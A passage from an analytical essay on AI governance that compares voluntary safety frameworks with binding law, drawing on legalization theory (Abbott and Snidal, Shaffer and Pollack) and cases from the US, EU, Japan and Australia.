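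One example is the internal grievance procedure. American civil rights law forbade discrimination without saying how employers should prevent it, and many employers set up such procedures. Judges at first mentioned them occasionally, then treated them as relevant, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as part of a defence in certain harassment cases.

Safety frameworks followed a similar path more quickly. A few companies' practice spread through the Seoul commitments and then became a legal duty in California, while the EU code defines best practice by what the leading developers do. AI developers adopted their frameworks before the law was written, whereas the employers Edelman studied were responding to an existing law. If her account continues to hold, courts will gradually treat having and following a framework as evidence of reasonable care. California's lawsuit against OpenAI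 may give an early indication of whether they will.

American rules on government AI purchases count against this explanation. The Pentagon refused to let Anthropic define acceptable use, and a federal appeals court upheld one of the resulting penalties. Governments have more freedom to impose their own meaning when they buy a product for their own use. Even the EU code departs from company practice in one clear respect, the separate risk executive.

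### Soft law as a choice or a stage

Kenneth Abbott, a legal scholar, and Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, think governments may sensibly prefer soft law. Their scale comes from *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, and measures legal arrangements by three characteristics: obligation (whether the parties are bound), precision (how exactly the rules define conduct) and delegation (whether a third party can interpret and apply them). Hard law scores high on all three, and soft law scores lower on at least one.

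Besides being fast, soft law requires governments to give up less sovereignty and helps parties with different interests compromise. It is sometimes a step toward hard law and is often useful in its own right.

The ten cases show that the three characteristics can change independently. The OECD made the Hiroshima code more precise by turning it into a questionnaire, without adding any obligation or outside judge. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern across 20 jurisdictions, where 15 of 20 binding documents do not define the class of general-purpose or generative models they apply to, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do.

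Japan's procurement guideline is a strong example of soft law as a useful choice. It is precise and checkable without being law. One anonymous Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey", and the tender process gives bidders a commercial reason to do so. The government can also revise the guideline within about a year, as it did in 2026.

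Australia is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that voluntary principles are a stage on the way to binding rules. Its government had a binding version of its guardrails ready for consultation but dropped it fifteen months later. By then the responsible minister had left, though the technology had not become less risky.

Abbott and Snidal's theory covers both hardening and softening, so it cannot predict which will happen, though they could fairly reply that Australia made a different choice. The order in the EU also differed from the one they describe. The AI Act came first, and the voluntary code followed to explain how developers could comply with it.

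Voluntary and binding rules can also obstruct each other. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two often act as antagonists in international governance, and criticise the existing literature for treating them almost exclusively as alternatives or complements. The antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI is a domestic example, because the risk of breaching competition law gives laboratories a reason to keep making separate promises, as they did in Seoul, instead of agreeing on shared limits.
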